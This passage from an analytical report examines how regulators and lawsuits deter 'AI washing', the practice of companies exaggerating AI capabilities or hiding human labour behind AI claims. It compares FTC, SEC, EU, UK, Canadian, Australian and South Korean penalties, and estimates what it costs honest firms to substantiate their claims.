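The order also makes a second offense much more expensive, because the FTC can then seek up to $53,088 for each violation. If a court treated 200 false sales pitches as separate violations, the maximum would be about $10.6 million, just enough to deter the vendor in the example. The record-keeping and undercover visits also raise the chance of getting caught. But all this applies only to a company the FTC has already caught, and a salesperson who leaves to start another business can largely escape it.

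Mandatory customer notices may also cost a company revenue. If the notice that the FTC made DoNotPay send led 1,000 people to cancel subscriptions worth $100 a year, the company would lose $100,000 annually, more than half of what it paid the FTC. The actual effect is unknown, and a bland legal email probably drives away fewer customers than a news story about the company's misleading "robot lawyer" claims.

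Holmes gave up 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC wants the same kind of bar for Nate's founder. This is a serious sanction for a career executive, but it doesn't stop a founder from running another private startup, where outsiders have the hardest time checking for hidden workers.

Unlike a financial penalty, prison deters people who have no money to lose, and neither an insurer nor an employer can serve the sentence for them. A founder who would accept a 10% risk of a $200,000 penalty to complete a funding round might not accept a 10% risk of a year in prison. But prosecutors have used this threat only for alleged fraud on investors, and Kubient's former chief executive was sentenced mainly for accounting fraud.

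### The cost of private lawsuits

Private lawsuits probably cost listed companies more than government penalties do. GigaCloud's $2.75 million settlement with its shareholders was larger than the combined payments of every company in the table except FBA Machine. Apple's proposed settlement over missing iPhone features is much larger, at $250 million.

These suits are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts five AI-related shareholder suits in 2020, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Its total since 2020 is 72, fewer than the 87 in CRA's count. The 15 suits made up 13% of the main category of filings in that half-year, but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in share value at the end of the periods covered by the suits.

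That figure is weak evidence about deterrence of AI washing, because it measures how far share prices fell, and companies usually pay a tiny part of such losses. Cornerstone's category is also broad, with five of its 15 suits concerning data centers. Two suits accounted for most of the losses under Cornerstone's other measure, which starts from the highest share price. Still, a significant majority of the 51 AI-related shareholder suits that Fortune (2026) discusses, which cover five years, allege overstatement.

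Shareholder settlements also grew in number and value in the first half of 2026, while dismissals declined slightly, according to Cooley's (2026) summary of reports by the consulting firms Cornerstone and NERA. These trends cover all shareholder suits, not only AI cases.

Lawsuits are a poorly targeted deterrent. A company that told the truth still has to pay lawyers to get a weak case dismissed, and insurance usually covers much of the cost when a company that misled people settles. Startups without listed shares, such as Nate, rarely face class actions.

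### Whether companies changed their claims

Evidence that enforcement has made AI claims more accurate is hard to find. In the best examples, Presto, Workado and Cox corrected or dropped their claims well before the agencies investigating them announced any settlement. If the investigations caused these changes, the agencies' attention may have mattered more than the eventual payment. But Cox had also faced bad publicity, so the FTC may have had little to do with its decision.

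Evidence about other companies is weaker. In a study of more than 30,000 annual reports from US public companies, described in The Regulatory Review, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Most of the warnings lacked detail. The rise is weak evidence of deterrence because the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases only in March 2024, and ChatGPT had given companies an obvious reason to mention AI well before that. Another team, led by Ilan Strauss, found that about two-thirds of companies' AI disclosures emphasized benefits without covering significant risks.

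The growing number of cases doesn't show whether penalties deter, either. Cases could be increasing because penalties fail to deter, because many more companies now sell AI, or because agencies and lawyers are looking harder for misleading claims.

Researchers could test deterrence directly with archived web pages. They could compare the share of companies selling AI text detectors that advertised an accuracy figure before and after the Workado case with the same shares for companies selling AI translation tools. Suppose the share fell from 60% to 45% among detector companies and from 60% to 55% among translation companies. The case would then account for a drop of about 10 percentage points, if nothing else had affected only the detector companies. The researchers would also need to check whether the removed figures were false, since the aim is not to deter accurate claims.

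### Other countries' fines

Several other legal systems let authorities or courts fine a company for a first misleading claim. The table shows the maximum fine for a company that has a turnover of 5 million in local currency and gained 1 million from a false claim.

| System | Maximum fine | For the example company |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | 200,000, or more in some countries |
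| United Kingdom | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | 500,000 |
| Canada | C$10 million or three times the gain, whichever is higher | 10 million |
| Australia | The highest of a fixed sum (A$50 million when the current system began in 2022), three times the gain, or in some cases 30% of turnover | 50 million or more |

Fines based on turnover work well against large companies but badly against small ones. The EU and UK maximums in the example are below the gain, so they wouldn't deter the company by themselves even if it were certain to get caught. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the Canadian and Australian maximums could deter it or come very close, but only if a court imposed them and the company could pay.

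The EU's main law against misleading AI marketing is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which national authorities enforce. It bans misleading claims and leaving out information that consumers need to make a decision, and traders must be able to prove their factual claims. It mainly protects consumers, so a restaurant chain that buys an ordering system would have to rely on other rules. The EU AI Act has larger fines, but its duty to mark AI-generated content doesn't cover hidden human workers. A provider that breaches that duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

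In June 2025, in a case under EU consumer law, Italy's competition authority questioned whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Like the FTC, the authority accepted a change in what the company told users instead of a large payment.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gained the power in April 2025 to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court. The first eight cases it opened under this power concerned online pricing and sales tactics rather than AI. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, can't impose fines, but it publishes its rulings, gets advertisements withdrawn and can refer persistent offenders to public authorities. Its strength is detection, with an automated system that scanned about 28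 million advertisements in 2024. A scan can find small companies that promise "98% accuracy", so that staff can ask for the evidence, but it can't show whether typists are doing the work credited to AI.

Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had led about 2.7 million subscribers to think they must either accept the Copilot AI assistant at a higher price or cancel, when a cheaper plan without Copilot was available. The case shows that the regulator will sue large AI companies. Because it concerns hiding a choice rather than exaggerating AI, it doesn't show how the regulator would treat a company that concealed human work behind claims about AI.

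### South Korea's faster approach

South Korea has the most direct program against AI washing. Between May and July 2025, the Korea Fair Trade Commission reviewed advertisements on major shopping sites such as Naver and Coupang. It found 20 suspected cases involving home appliances and electronics, and in many of them sellers described simple sensor-based automation as AI, according to MLex (2025). The sellers voluntarily corrected or deleted the advertisements.

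The KFTC has since tightened its rules. It set up a team to monitor advertising in March 2026, and higher fines for repeat violators took effect in July, according to Chambers. A rule in effect since September 3 requires companies to support their claims about AI products' performance within a set period, according to MLex's *South Korea requires businesses to substantiate AI-related advertising claims* (2026).

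Under the published draft, a company has 15 days to produce its evidence after the KFTC asks for it. If a disaster, merger or similar event prevents this, the company can get up to 15 more days once the problem ends, down from 30. If it keeps advertising without producing the evidence, the KFTC can order the advertisement suspended. Herald Business gives "made safer through AI technology" as an example of a claim that needs evidence.

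Stopping false claims early deters companies by reducing what they gain. Suppose a false accuracy claim earns a company $50,000 a month. If it runs for 20 months, roughly as long as Workado's did, the company gains $1 million, and with a 10% chance of getting caught, the sanction must exceed $10 million to deter it. If the regulator routinely stopped such claims after two months, the gain would be only $100,000, and the sanction would only have to exceed $1 million, which even a small company might be able to pay. But the regulator would have to notice the claim within those two months.

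The Korean rule works better against unsupported numbers than against hidden human labor. A vendor whose typists get 98% of orders right could send the KFTC genuine test results within 15 days, and the regulator would have to ask who entered the orders to learn that people did the work. South Korea also requires advertisers to label AI-generated "virtual persons" who endorse products, but like the EU's transparency rules, this requirement covers disclosure of AI use, not of human involvement.

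South Korea's experience modestly supports using a quick procedure that makes companies produce their evidence, and gives weaker support for heavier fines. The sellers fixed the 20 advertisements before the higher fines took effect, although they may have done so partly because they knew the KFTC could punish them. It is too early to know whether the 2026 changes have reduced false claims. None of the other countries' laws specifically requires a company to disclose the people behind an AI service, so these countries also provide no evidence on whether such a requirement would work.

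Wen and Guo found that when Chinese companies in an industry talked more about AI, the industry later produced fewer high-quality patents. They recommend that regulators use software to compare the text and images in companies' disclosures and flag mismatches. This would increase the chance of detection without increasing fines, though it would work better for misleading investor slides than for a hidden call center.

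### What honest companies spend

Few published figures seem to exist on what honest companies spend to support their AI claims, but a rough calculation for the drive-through vendor suggests it needn't be much. To advertise 98% accuracy, the vendor could have two people each check the same 1,000 randomly chosen orders against the recordings. At three minutes per order and $20 an hour, this would cost $2,000. If 980 orders were correct, the margin of error would be slightly under one percentage point. Reporting the automation rate should cost even less, because the vendor's logs already record who entered each order. With four tests a year and a lawyer to review the advertising, the total might be $20,000 to $30,000. That is a small expense for a company with national contracts but a burden for one with three employees. South Korea's regulator has tried to reduce this burden by giving companies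 a checklist for assessing their own advertisements.

Claims about professional work cost much more to test. Suppose DoNotPay had compared its chatbot with lawyers on 200 tasks, and each task took three hours of lawyers' time, including grading, at $300 an hour. The test would have cost $180,000, and the company paid $193,000 for making such claims without one. Skipping the test would therefore have saved a company almost as much as it later paid, even if it was certain to get caught.
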